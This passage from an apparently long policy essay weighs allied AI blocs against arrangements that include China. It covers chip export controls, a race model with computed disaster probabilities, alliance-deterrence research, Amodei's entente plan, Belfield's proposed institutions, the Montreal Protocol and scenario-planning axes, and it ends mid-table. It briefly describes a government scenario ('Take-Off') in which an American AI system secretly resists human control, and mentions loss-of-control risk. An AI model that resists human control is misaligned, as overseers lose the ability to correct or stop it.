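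Both effects can occur together. A developer in Hangzhou that loses access to rented chips may train a weaker model this year and order Huawei chips for next year. The controls would slow China's models at first and speed up its chip industry later. China is responding mostly to American policy, although Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of chipmaking machines since 2023. There is no comparable evidence that China has built AI faster because the G7 wrote a code of conduct.

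### A model of the race

Even if China speeds up, the danger might not grow. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

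The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*, which is 0 with no precaution and 1 with full precaution. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In a disaster, every team gets 0. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.3. Overtaking would then be worth about *s* − 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower holds back as long as

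*s* − 0.3 ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.3 ÷ *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its precautions at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same technology and lead, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts precautions from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent.

Extra teams also tend to increase the danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer competitor. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five. The table gives the average chance of disaster when all capabilities are known.

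| | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams | 60% | 79% | 83% |
| Two teams | 35% | 59% | 67% |

A bloc could change both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Suppose four of the five teams belong to allied countries and merge into one joint project. If enmity stays at 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 35 per cent. If the merger frightens the excluded team and enmity doubles to 0.8, the chance falls only to 59 per cent. Above an enmity of about 0.84, the merger makes disaster more likely.

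No existing allied group has merged any teams. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still compete with one another under the Hiroshima code, and Pax Silica helps several countries build up their AI industries. In the model's terms, today's groups may be raising enmity without removing a competitor. A merger would help only if it removed the leader's closest competitor. If a Chinese developer is second and every other allied team is further behind, merging the allies doesn't change the leader's margin over the Chinese developer, so any rise in enmity does harm with no offsetting benefit.

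Chip controls can widen the lead and raise enmity at the same time. If a control doubles both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's precautions stay at 0.5. The control reduces the danger if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity, and increases it if enmity grows more. Much of the argument over chip policy concerns these two effects, but nobody has a good measure of enmity between the United States and China.

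#### What an allied safety rule does in the model

The same set-up can model allies that bind only their own developers. Suppose an allied developer leads a Chinese rival by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. Without any rule, the allied developer wins with precautions of 0.5. The allies then pass a law that sets a minimum level of precautions.

| Minimum precaution for the ally | Winner | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
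|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ally | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | Rival | Just under 0.4 | About 60% |
| 0.9 | Rival | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |

Under the moderate rule, the rival wins by taking fewer precautions than the ally would have taken with no rule, which is the outcome critics of allied coordination fear. Under the strict rule, the rival can be fairly careful and still win, so the world is safer than before. The critics' third step therefore holds under the moderate rule but not the strict one, even though the rivalry is the same.

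The strict rule would be hard to keep, though. The allied government gets 0.5 when its developer wins without a rule and about 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) when the rival wins under the strict rule, so it would face strong pressure to repeal the rule. The example also assumes that the rival knows the rule and can adjust its precautions exactly, which no real laboratory could do.

*Racing to the precipice* also reports that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A leader that does not know how close its rival is has less reason to cut its precautions to a precise level. By this logic, exchanging test results that showed Chinese models had nearly caught up could make American developers less careful. Sharing a method for preventing accidents would not have this effect, since it need not reveal how good anyone's models are.

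The model fits technologies in which the first to succeed gets most of the reward, as EA Forum's *AI race* notes. AI may not be one of them, since a developer that finishes six months late could still earn billions and would then have less reason to gamble on being first. The model also leaves out treaties, inspections and second chances, so its percentages illustrate how the causes interact but do not estimate real risk.

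### Evidence from military alliances

Military alliances offer a much longer record of what happens when some states combine and leave others out. The Standard likens Pax Silica and WAICO to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Political scientists disagree about whether alliances prevent attacks or provoke them.

Brett Ashley Leeds argued in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003) that alliances can discourage or encourage conflict, depending on what the allies promise. An alliance gives a potential attacker information about who would join a fight. Leeds examined pairs of states between 1816 and 1944 to see whether one started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force. Promises to defend the target made a dispute less likely, while promises to help the challenger attack, or to stay out of the way, made one more likely.

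A state whose alliance requires a high level of peacetime military coordination is 23 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute than one whose alliance requires little, according to Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015).

*Do Alliances Really Deter* (Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, 2015) used a different method and reached a less favourable result. It divided history into ten-year periods, recorded whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after. *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2015) summarises this evidence as showing that alliances do not prevent war, and suggests that governments should judge alliances by their other benefits.

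Comparing conflict before and after an alliance forms can mislead, because states often form alliances when they expect trouble. Suppose a government signs a defence pact because its neighbour is massing troops, and the neighbour attacks two years later. The neighbour may have decided to attack before the government signed the pact. Comparing states with and without alliances has a similar problem, because states in dangerous regions are more likely to seek allies.

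Leeds and Jesse Johnson defended the deterrence view in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017). James Morrow then reanalysed both camps' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and found evidence that each might be right about different cases. Alliances deterred where the two sides had a recent history of conflict or alliances, and seemed to provoke only where they had none. One possible reason is that a new alliance signals hostility to a state that had no quarrel with its members, whereas an established rival learns little from it about its opponent's intentions.

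Morrow's result concerns military force. The allies in these studies promised to fight, and the prospect of facing several armies deters an attacker. Pax Silica contains no such promise, and a country that joins the institutes' network does not promise to defend Kenya. So even though the United States and China are established rivals, Morrow's result may not imply that an allied pact is more likely to deter China than to provoke it.

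The nearest equivalent in AI is protection against economic pressure. If China stopped selling gallium to Japan, the other members of Pax Silica could share their supplies. Sharing would reduce the damage and give Beijing less reason to try a cut-off. The pact has not yet arranged this, and even if it did, the arrangement would not show whether Chinese developers were taking fewer precautions. No study of alliances measures developers' precautions, so this research is better evidence about coercion between states than about a race to build AI.

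### Whether rivalry comes first

Blocs and rivalry could also be strongly correlated because rivalry produces blocs. The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, seven months before the G7 launched the Hiroshima Process and three years before Pax Silica. A government that already fears China has reason both to restrict its own exports and to look for partners. Blocs and rivalry would then appear together even if the blocs had no effect on China.

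The events of November 2026 partly support this explanation. The chip rule did not result from the San Francisco Declaration. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* traces it to a domestic scandal at Nvidia, including the company's sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China. In The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026), the historian Chris Miller writes that the two countries were already preparing before November.

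Blocs can worsen a rivalry that existed before them. A government that joins a pact out of fear may give its rival a new reason to be afraid, as in Jervis's security dilemma. Measuring how much the pact adds would require a comparison with the same rivalry without the pact, and no such comparison exists for AI.

The scandal allows a limited test of how China reacts to a denial of goods, because Washington's timing had little to do with anything Beijing had just done. China first threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended a concession. Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to return at the end of November, and the commerce ministry suspended it until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed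 in force.

China's actions were therefore milder than its words. But the new suspension lasts only two months, while the previous one lasted a year, so Beijing can still retaliate soon. It also had other reasons to wait. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop a spiral of further export controls and that Trump was its best hope of doing so.

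Her explanation suggests that a threatened government may become more willing to talk because it wants the pressure to end, an effect that critics of allied pressure tend to overlook. Retaliation can also calm a rivalry. GZERO Media recounts that China responded to Trump's 2025 tariffs so effectively that he backed down and the two sides agreed to a truce. That dispute was about trade rather than how carefully to build AI systems, but it shows that retaliation need not lead to endless escalation.

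Ten governments signed the allied pact on a Sunday, and Washington filed the chip rule on Monday. Trump and Xi still met that Thursday and, according to the Chinese account, pledged greater cooperation on AI. Beijing evidently did not see the pact as a reason to stop talking, which suggests that coordination among allies does not reliably ruin relations with the excluded power.

The talks might still have achieved more without the pact and the rule. Chinese officials may have withheld an offer on testing or incident reports that nobody outside the talks knew about. But VOA reports that the incident channel planned in September was not yet operating when the ten governments signed the pact, so the pact cannot explain a delay that had already begun.

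A week is also a short time to look for damage. A Chinese company that decides in November to cut its safety testing may not release the resulting model until spring, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Better evidence may come early in 2027. The suspension of the metals ban ends on 27 January, the wider trade truce expires the same month, and data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February to get American licences. If China then cuts off the metals, it will matter whether it cites the allied pact or only the chip rule.

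## Whether an allied group can grow into a global arrangement

Supporters of starting with allies propose that a few like-minded states agree on strict rules, make membership valuable, and let other states in once they accept the rules. They are counting on the possibility that China could resent the group for years and still join later, if joining became worth more than staying out.

### The case for starting with allies

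Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out such a plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer more and more countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Amodei hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. He called the plan an "entente" and compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

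Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, keeps most of this. Coalition members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The main addition is common safety rules. Amodei wants governments to require outside tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government could block a model that failed, and the coalition would keep its members' tests compatible.

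The terms of entry have also changed. In 2024, an outsider earned its share by supporting a strategy to promote democracy. In Amodei's 2026 version, democracies start the coalition and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world has joined. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Amodei had warned about such repression in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

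The best argument for starting with an allied group is that it gives the states that want strict tests more bargaining power. A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips can offer them to reluctant states in return for accepting the tests. If every state negotiates together from the start, the states that want strict tests have little to offer.

A small group can also act sooner. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that regional groups are moving fast enough to make rules effective while superpower rivalry delays global ones. An adaptation of the article on Huxiu, a Chinese news site, contrasts the EU's binding AI Act with non-binding summit communiqués. Even if no other state joins, the founding members still have common tests and a larger lead, whereas a failed universal negotiation may leave them with nothing.

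Amodei has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, though his plan would also let governments block Anthropic's own models.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence, so the coalition that built it first would also be the first to lose control of it. This objection counts against racing for a lead but not against allied safety tests. Under the 2026 version, governments could stop a model that its developer could not control, but each stop would reduce the lead that was supposed to attract new members.

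### Separate institutions for allies and for everyone

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, divides the work among four institutions instead of giving one coalition a single entry rule. Belfield models two of them on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

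| Institution | What it would do | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Assess the largest training runs and audit data centres | Any state with frontier developers, including China |
| International AI Agency | Write common safeguards, monitor compliance and share benefits | Probably US allies, without China |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop sales of the best AI chips to states that the agency has not certified | Supplier states would run it, and any certified state could buy |
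| Joint frontier project | Train the most capable models | The United States, its allies and their companies |

Suppose Brazil wants 50,000 of the newest AI chips. It would first pass a law requiring risk assessments for very large training runs, then let the agency check that it was enforcing the law. Once the agency had certified Brazil, companies in the supplier states could sell it the chips. If Brazil later refused inspections, the sales would stop. Its existing chips would keep working, but Belfield expects each generation to become outdated within months or years, so Brazil could not compete for long with the chips it had.

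Only a few suppliers would have to agree. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield sees a good reason to include China in the agency, since developers would have less chance to undercut one another on safety. He still expects general rivalry, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fear of espionage to keep China out. He excludes China from the joint project because of the risk of theft. The project could, however, share some test results with China and accept inspections, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties.

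The Secure Chips Agreement would thus be China's main way to benefit, and Belfield points out that today's export controls offer no such route. But China would have to open its data centres to an agency whose rules it had not helped to write. The reward might also shrink over time, because if the joint project went well, Belfield would let the project buy the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively for a period. Certified outsiders would then get the previous generation, so China could comply fully and still remain behind.

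### How other groups have grown

#### Admission in stages

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group that starts with the states keenest on cooperation and admits others over time can end up with deeper cooperation than one that starts with every state. If so, the trade-off between breadth and depth depends partly on the order in which states join.

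An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Nine states want developers to wait while testers examine each new AI model. One state wants a wait of 90 days, the next wants 80, and so on down to 10. Each state votes for whichever option is closer to its preference, and any change to the rule needs three-quarters of the votes.

If all nine states start together with no waiting period, seven must agree to introduce one. Any seven will include at least one state that wants 30 days or less and prefers no wait to one of more than 60 days, so the group cannot agree on more than 60 days.

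If the three most eager states start alone, they might choose 80 days. The others then join one at a time, accepting the rule because membership gives them something they want. With seven members, five want a shorter wait, but they need six votes. The eighth member gives them the sixth vote. However, one of the six wants 70 days, and it will not vote for 60 or less because that is no closer to 70 than 80 is. The wait therefore stays above 60 days, even after the ninth member joins.

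The result depends on the voting rule. If a simple majority could change the waiting period, both groups would end up at 50 days, the middle preference. Staged admission therefore protects a strict rule only if newcomers can't easily loosen it. The European Union has grown from six members to 27 in roughly this way. Each new member has had to adopt existing EU law, and treaty changes need every member's consent.

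The same protection could discourage China from joining. A state that wants to shape the rules has little reason to enter a group where it can hardly change them. Luxembourg or Kenya may accept such limited influence, but China might not, having just founded its own organisation in Shanghai.

#### A tariff on outsiders

Staged admission also assumes that outsiders want to join. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club that countries would have a reason to join. Members would adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Any country could join by adopting the carbon price.

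Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the club attracted essentially no members at any of these prices. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left the club well short of full membership.

Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods a year to the club, and joining would cost it $2 billion. If it stayed out, a 3 per cent tariff would cost its exporters up to $3 billion, so it would join. If the club were smaller and bought only $30 billion of the country's exports, the tariff would cost up to $0.9 billion and the country would stay out. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so a club needs large economies among its founders.

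An incentive that works for a mild rule can fail for a strict one. Access to chips might persuade Brazil to report its largest training runs, but it would probably not persuade China to give up a model its army wanted.

Nordhaus also wanted governments to change international trade law to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation, but no law would stop an excluded power from retaliating against an AI coalition.

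#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that used trade restrictions in this way. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. From 1990 members could not import ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries. It also provided for restrictions on products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could still trade with members if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

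Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

Scholars disagree about how much the trade restrictions contributed. Scott Barrett gave them much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) because they closed markets to countries that stayed out and removed the incentive to move factories there. But China and India had held out for money and joined soon after members agreed on the fund. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, and the rich countries had good reasons to act anyway. Members seldom used the restrictions because almost every country joined, but that doesn't show whether the threat was needed. The money, the substitutes and the threat all came within a few years of one another, so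 their effects are hard to separate.

The Protocol is also weaker support for a democracies-first plan than it may appear, because the Soviet Union was among the early members. The negotiators even made an allowance for Soviet factories already under construction. The treaty therefore shows that an arrangement open to everyone can start with a few dozen states and grow, but not that a group can leave out its main rival and bring it in later.

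### What growth requires

These cases suggest four conditions for an allied group to become a global one:

1. The group holds something that outsiders want.
2. Outsiders can meet the entry rule.
3. They believe the group will deliver what it offers.
4. The group's advantage lasts long enough to bring them in and keep them in.

#### Something outsiders want

At the end of 2026, the United States and its partners have most of the world's AI computing power, which is a valuable asset. Anthropic, an interested party, describes the democracies' lead as substantial, and Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with that. American private investment in AI was more than 23 times China's in 2025, according to figures Brookings cites, though the Chinese total leaves out much state-directed funding.

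Access to these chips and companies is valuable to a country such as Indonesia or Kazakhstan. China wants the chips too, but it refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for motors, missiles and precision machinery. The outsiders in Nordhaus's simulation could only pay the tariff or join, whereas China could also cut off these metals until the coalition's factories slowed down.

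The coalition would therefore have to bargain with China as another supplier rather than simply set terms for it as an applicant. China might offer rare-earth supplies as part of a deal for chips. Pax Silica's mines and refineries are meant to weaken China's position, but most are still only planned.

#### An entry rule they can meet

A state without frontier developers can easily comply with a safety rule. Kazakhstan could require tests of any model above a certain size and might not have to apply the rule for years. Inspecting data centres is harder because it requires specialists whom many governments do not employ. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by giving poorer countries time and money. Wasil and colleagues found comparable support in two security regimes. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of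 Chemical Weapons helps its members with peaceful uses of chemistry.

An AI coalition could pay for test laboratories and train their staff. Joining would be harder for the states the coalition most needs to regulate, because countries with advanced AI laboratories have more to give up and more secrets to protect.

#### An offer they believe

An outsider that accepts inspections in exchange for access needs to know that the access will continue. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave other governments reason to doubt that it will. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the department cited undefined national security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. The Lowy Institute's *Power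 dilution and the AI chokepoint* concluded that a foreign government can withdraw access to the best models on a whim, and that those who lose it have no recourse.

A promise of chips is safer for members than a promise of access to a model, because delivered chips sit in the buyer's own data centre. But Belfield discusses chips that would need a digital certificate from another party at regular intervals and would slow down or stop without it. This would help enforce the rules and discourage smuggling. It would also let Washington disable a member's computers remotely, so the member would depend on American goodwill even after paying for them. A shut-off that needed the consent of several governments would be less alarming.

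China has more reason than most countries to doubt a coalition's promise to share. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Amodei says a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A coalition with that much power would have little need to keep its promise.

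Outsiders would have more reason to trust the coalition if it gave them a formal say before its lead became decisive. One model is the IAEA's board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and the wider membership elects the other 22, as Wasil and colleagues describe. An AI agency with such a board would have to seat China if it ranked states' technical ability honestly.

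#### An advantage that lasts

Suppose access to allied chips and models is worth $5 billion a year to a government, and complying with the coalition's rules costs it $2 billion, so it joins. If free models then improve until the access is worth only $1 billion, it does better by leaving.

Open-weight models could have this effect. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. These figures predate the strongest models of 2026, so the gap may have changed. But if the gap is still only months, many governments could wait for a comparable free model and avoid the inspections.

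Two things make waiting to join less attractive. A country still needs chips to run a free model for millions of people, so the coalition's control over hardware matters even when the software is free. China has also considered restricting foreign access to its leading models, which would make the free alternative worse and membership more valuable.

The chip lead should last longer than the model lead, since a new chip industry takes years to build, but it may not last long enough. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its standard inspection terms about thirteen years after its founding. Amodei thinks that another year or two of current progress would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If both are right, the coalition will still be recruiting when the most dangerous systems arrive.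 China took almost four years to join the Montreal Protocol, even with money on offer and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals on the market.

The Protocol also had less trouble keeping its members, because once a factory had switched to a substitute, its owner had little reason to switch back. But a government that tests its models could gain from stopping at any time. To keep its members, an AI coalition would need either a continuing supply of new chips or a shared belief that untested models are dangerous.

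### Whether a test of democracy rules out China

A coalition that admits only democracies cannot admit China while the Communist Party holds a monopoly on power, however many other members it gains. Jordan Ryan, in the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, objects that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely ignores the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. The history supports Ryan, since the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA and worked out the text of the NPT with the United States, and neither the agency nor the treaty required it to hold free elections.

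The democracy test would cause trouble well before anyone applied it to China. The Huxiu article questions whether Turkey and India would count as democracies, and predicts that governments will fight over admission before the coalition exists. The allied groups of 2026 have not been strict about democracy. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed the San Francisco Declaration.

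Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, criticizes Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and worries about how the American military would use the power he wants to give it. Amodei shares some of this worry about democracies, and wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and limit surveillance. But the other members of an alliance could hardly expel the United States for failing to meet such limits while they depended on it for chips.

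One reply is that the 2026 version of the plan no longer requires a country to be a democracy, only to meet the coalition's standards. This helps more with Vietnam or Kazakhstan than with China, because one of the standards is rejecting AI-powered repression. China might agree to test whether its models can help with biological weapons but refuse to dismantle its surveillance system. The coalition would then have to either drop its demand on surveillance, which was part of its original purpose, or lose China's agreement on testing as well.

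Amodei also replies that the coalition would still be useful without China, because it would be in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments. That may be true of military rivalry, but it is less reassuring about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The coalition could make such an accident less likely only by denying China enough chips to build a dangerous model.

The most convincing reply is Belfield's proposal for separate institutions. The allies could keep their joint project closed and still sell chips to any country whose regulation passed inspection. Access to chips would then depend on what a country's developers do, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with non-members that met its limits. Washington and Beijing could settle the terms in direct talks, without China joining any institution.

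Whether this could work depends on what the export controls are for. If Washington wants to prevent unsafe development, China could gain access by proving that its development was safe. If Washington wants to stay ahead of China militarily, no inspection result would be enough to gain access, because a safe and capable Chinese model would still threaten that lead. American policy has so far mostly followed the military reasoning, and the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad has no exemption for Chinese developers that test their models carefully.

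Two older groups show how the entry rule matters. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which never admitted the Soviet Union. The allies closed it in 1994, and Russia helped found its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only after the Soviet state had collapsed. The World Trade Organization, which grew out of a 1947 agreement among 23 countries, admitted China in 2001 with the Communist Party still in power, because its entry test concerned tariffs and trade law. The negotiations took fifteen years, and American governments have complained ever since that China does not meet its commitments.

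## Whether scenario axes should track who coordinates

Planners who write AI scenarios today cannot know whether an allied group will keep its rival out, as CoCom did, or eventually let it in. If the difference matters, they may need a separate axis for it, because a single score for cooperation does not record who takes part. The case for such an axis has four premises:

1. Equally strict arrangements can have different results because different states belong to them.
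2. The state of relations between the United States and China does not settle who takes part.
3. Some policies do well under one membership and badly under another.
4. The extra information is worth a more complex set of scenarios.

The axis is worth adding only if all four hold.

### Whether members matter when the rules are equally strict

When the United States limits what its developers may build, the effect depends partly on how close behind China is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, says the United States might be able to pause AI development briefly on its own if its lead were large enough, but that with a small lead the pause would have to include China.

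Suppose American developers stop training frontier models for six months. If they start with a nine-month lead, they are still three months ahead when they resume, whatever China does. If they start with a four-month lead, a Chinese developer catches up after four months and spends the last two at the frontier with no limit on what it builds. The pause is equally strict in both cases, but over six months China's absence undermines it only when the lead is short. If the pause lasted several years, China's absence would matter in both cases, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up.

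The premise is weaker for published guidance on testing, which Chinese developers can use anyway. Membership mainly affects whether they trust the guidance and whether it suits their models.

Strictness and membership are also hard to separate in practice, since admitting a reluctant power may loosen the rules. That makes a strict universal arrangement less likely than a lax one, but a planner should discard a combination only if it makes no sense. The chemical weapons treaty shows that strict rules and universal membership can go together.

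### Whether US–China relations settle the matter

An obvious objection is that an axis for who coordinates with whom would duplicate the axis for US-China relations. On this view, rivals form blocs and friends build joint institutions, so a planner who has already recorded how well the United States and China get on would learn nothing from the new axis. If this were right, two of the four cells below would be empty.

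| | Allied bloc | Arrangement that includes the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile relations | CoCom: from 1949 the United States and its allies control exports to the Soviet bloc | Bletchley Declaration: the United States and China both sign in November 2023, about two weeks after Washington tightens its chip rules |
| Friendly or improving relations | San Francisco Declaration: ten governments sign in November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi meet | World Trade Organization: China joins in 2001 with American support |

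The cell for a bloc under friendly relations has the weakest example, because relations in November 2026 were better than a year earlier but hardly friendly. A clearer case would be if the two powers ended their trade dispute while the G7 made its code of conduct binding, simply because seven similar governments can agree on a law sooner than eight that include China.

Bletchley is also a modest example, since its declaration required little of anyone. A better one comes from the Cold War, when the United States belonged to CoCom, which restricted Western exports to the Soviet Union, while both countries were parties to the binding nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their relations alone therefore cannot have determined the membership of either arrangement.

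Relations still make some memberships more likely than others. Suppose that of ten plausible futures with hostile relations, eight have blocs and two have an arrangement that includes both powers. A planner who left out membership would describe eight correctly. Officials would be least prepared for the other two, and scenario planning exists largely to prepare people for such cases.

The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank behind the "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy" scenarios, faced the same problem when it chose its variables. It began with 25 and kept nine, partly by removing those that mainly caused or resulted from others. It kept both escalating rivalry between the United States and China and a multilateral agreement on AI safety. The centre's typical story of escalation has no treaty, so it evidently expects the two to be related, but it did not think either could replace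 the other.

### Which policies depend on membership

Planners could use the GO-Science scenarios to test a policy that would let British hospitals buy only AI models that have passed a common international safety test. Suppose ten models suit the hospitals, six American and four Chinese, and developers take the test only if their government belongs to the arrangement.

In the allied world, where China stays out, the rule would leave hospitals with six models, and the American suppliers could probably charge more. In the joint world, where China takes part, all ten models would be tested and hospitals would lose only those that failed. A second policy, building a British laboratory to check untested foreign models, would be valuable in the allied world but nearly redundant in the joint one. A planner who scored both worlds 4 out of 5 for cooperation would see no reason to expect either policy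 to work better in one than in the other.

Many policies would not be affected by which countries coordinate. The success of a retraining scheme for accountants depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how many jobs they cut, and very little on whether China belongs to a testing network. GO-Science writes its scenarios for every part of government and suggests that policy teams develop more specific versions for their own areas. Departments responsible for trade, security or buying AI systems have good reason to include membership in their versions, while an employment department has much less reason to do so.

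### How four scenario sets treat an allied bloc

The allied world, in which ten countries adopt binding tests and China does not, is a useful check on existing scenario sets. A set that records which countries take part should distinguish this world both from one without rules and from one in which China takes part.

Allied coordination can fall at either end of the global cooperation axis in GO-Science's 2026 scenarios. In "Augmented Growth", allies agree on safety standards and global cooperation scores 5. In "Take-Off", where an American system secretly resists human control during an arms race, "AI alliance" blocs have spread and cooperation scores 1. The two futures differ mainly in how hostile the states are and whether they use their alliances for safety or for advantage.

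The other scores have similar problems. "Slow Burn" gets a 3 although its paragraph on cooperation mentions no agreement. In that scenario, competition continues, governments restrict trade in AI inputs, and good cyber defences keep attacks from escalating. "Transformation Economy" gets a 1 mainly because countries such as Britain have come to depend on foreign technology. The evidence behind the axis covers international cooperation, armed conflict and supply chains, so one number summarises three subjects, even though one can improve while another worsens. Readers can often tell from the narrative, but not from the score, who coordinates with whom.

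The Centre for Future Generations uses nine yes-or-no variables and records membership only in combination with other conditions. The answer for a multilateral safety agreement is "yes" only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts AI development above some threshold. A world where only allies coordinate is therefore a "no", like a world with no coordination. A strict treaty between the United States and China alone would also be a "no", even though it would bind most frontier developers.

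Most readers will not see those nine variables, because Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its scenarios with only two: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. The second is a poor measure of coordination between governments, since one American company could dominate the market whether or not the United States had signed a treaty with China.

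The OECD's 2024 scenario matrix crosses "safety and responsibility" with "inclusion and access", which gives one ideal outcome, one worst case and two futures that achieve one aim at the expense of the other. The second axis sounds closer to membership, but the OECD describes the ideal as trustworthy AI that benefits everyone, which concerns who gains from AI more than who writes the rules. The ten allies could come close to this ideal by giving poorer countries cheap access to tested models, without giving those countries, or China, any say over the tests.

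The OECD's participants discussed global power dynamics under all four scenarios, so that theme does not distinguish one scenario from another. The OECD (2024) meeting that used the scenarios also varied who took part. Non-members, business and trade unions joined the discussion of global AI governance, and then the member states alone considered what it meant for the OECD.

Each of the four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* implies who takes part. The halt is global, the national project is American, the standoff is mostly between the United States and China, and light regulation requires no coordination between states. None matches the allied world. The paper treats other countries' part in the American project only as an open question, and lists access to AI and the threat of sanctions among the possible ways to bring them in.

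This makes it hard to draw conclusions about membership from the agenda's risk ratings. The agenda rates the risk of war as low under the global halt and high under the American project. But the halt stops dangerous development and includes China, while the project speeds up development and leaves China out. Some of the lower risk may come from stopping and some from including China, and the ratings don't show how much comes from each. A rating for a halt among allies alone would help, because it would differ from the global halt only in membership.

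### Four ways to design the axis

A planner could keep one axis for the strength of coordination, add another for membership, or replace both with one for whether the same rules bind the United States and China. The planner could also use a list of types instead of scales. The table compares these designs for a scenario set like GO-Science's, which has five uncertainties besides global cooperation, each with two extremes.

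| Design | Possible values | Combinations with the five other axes | Pairs of outcomes to check |
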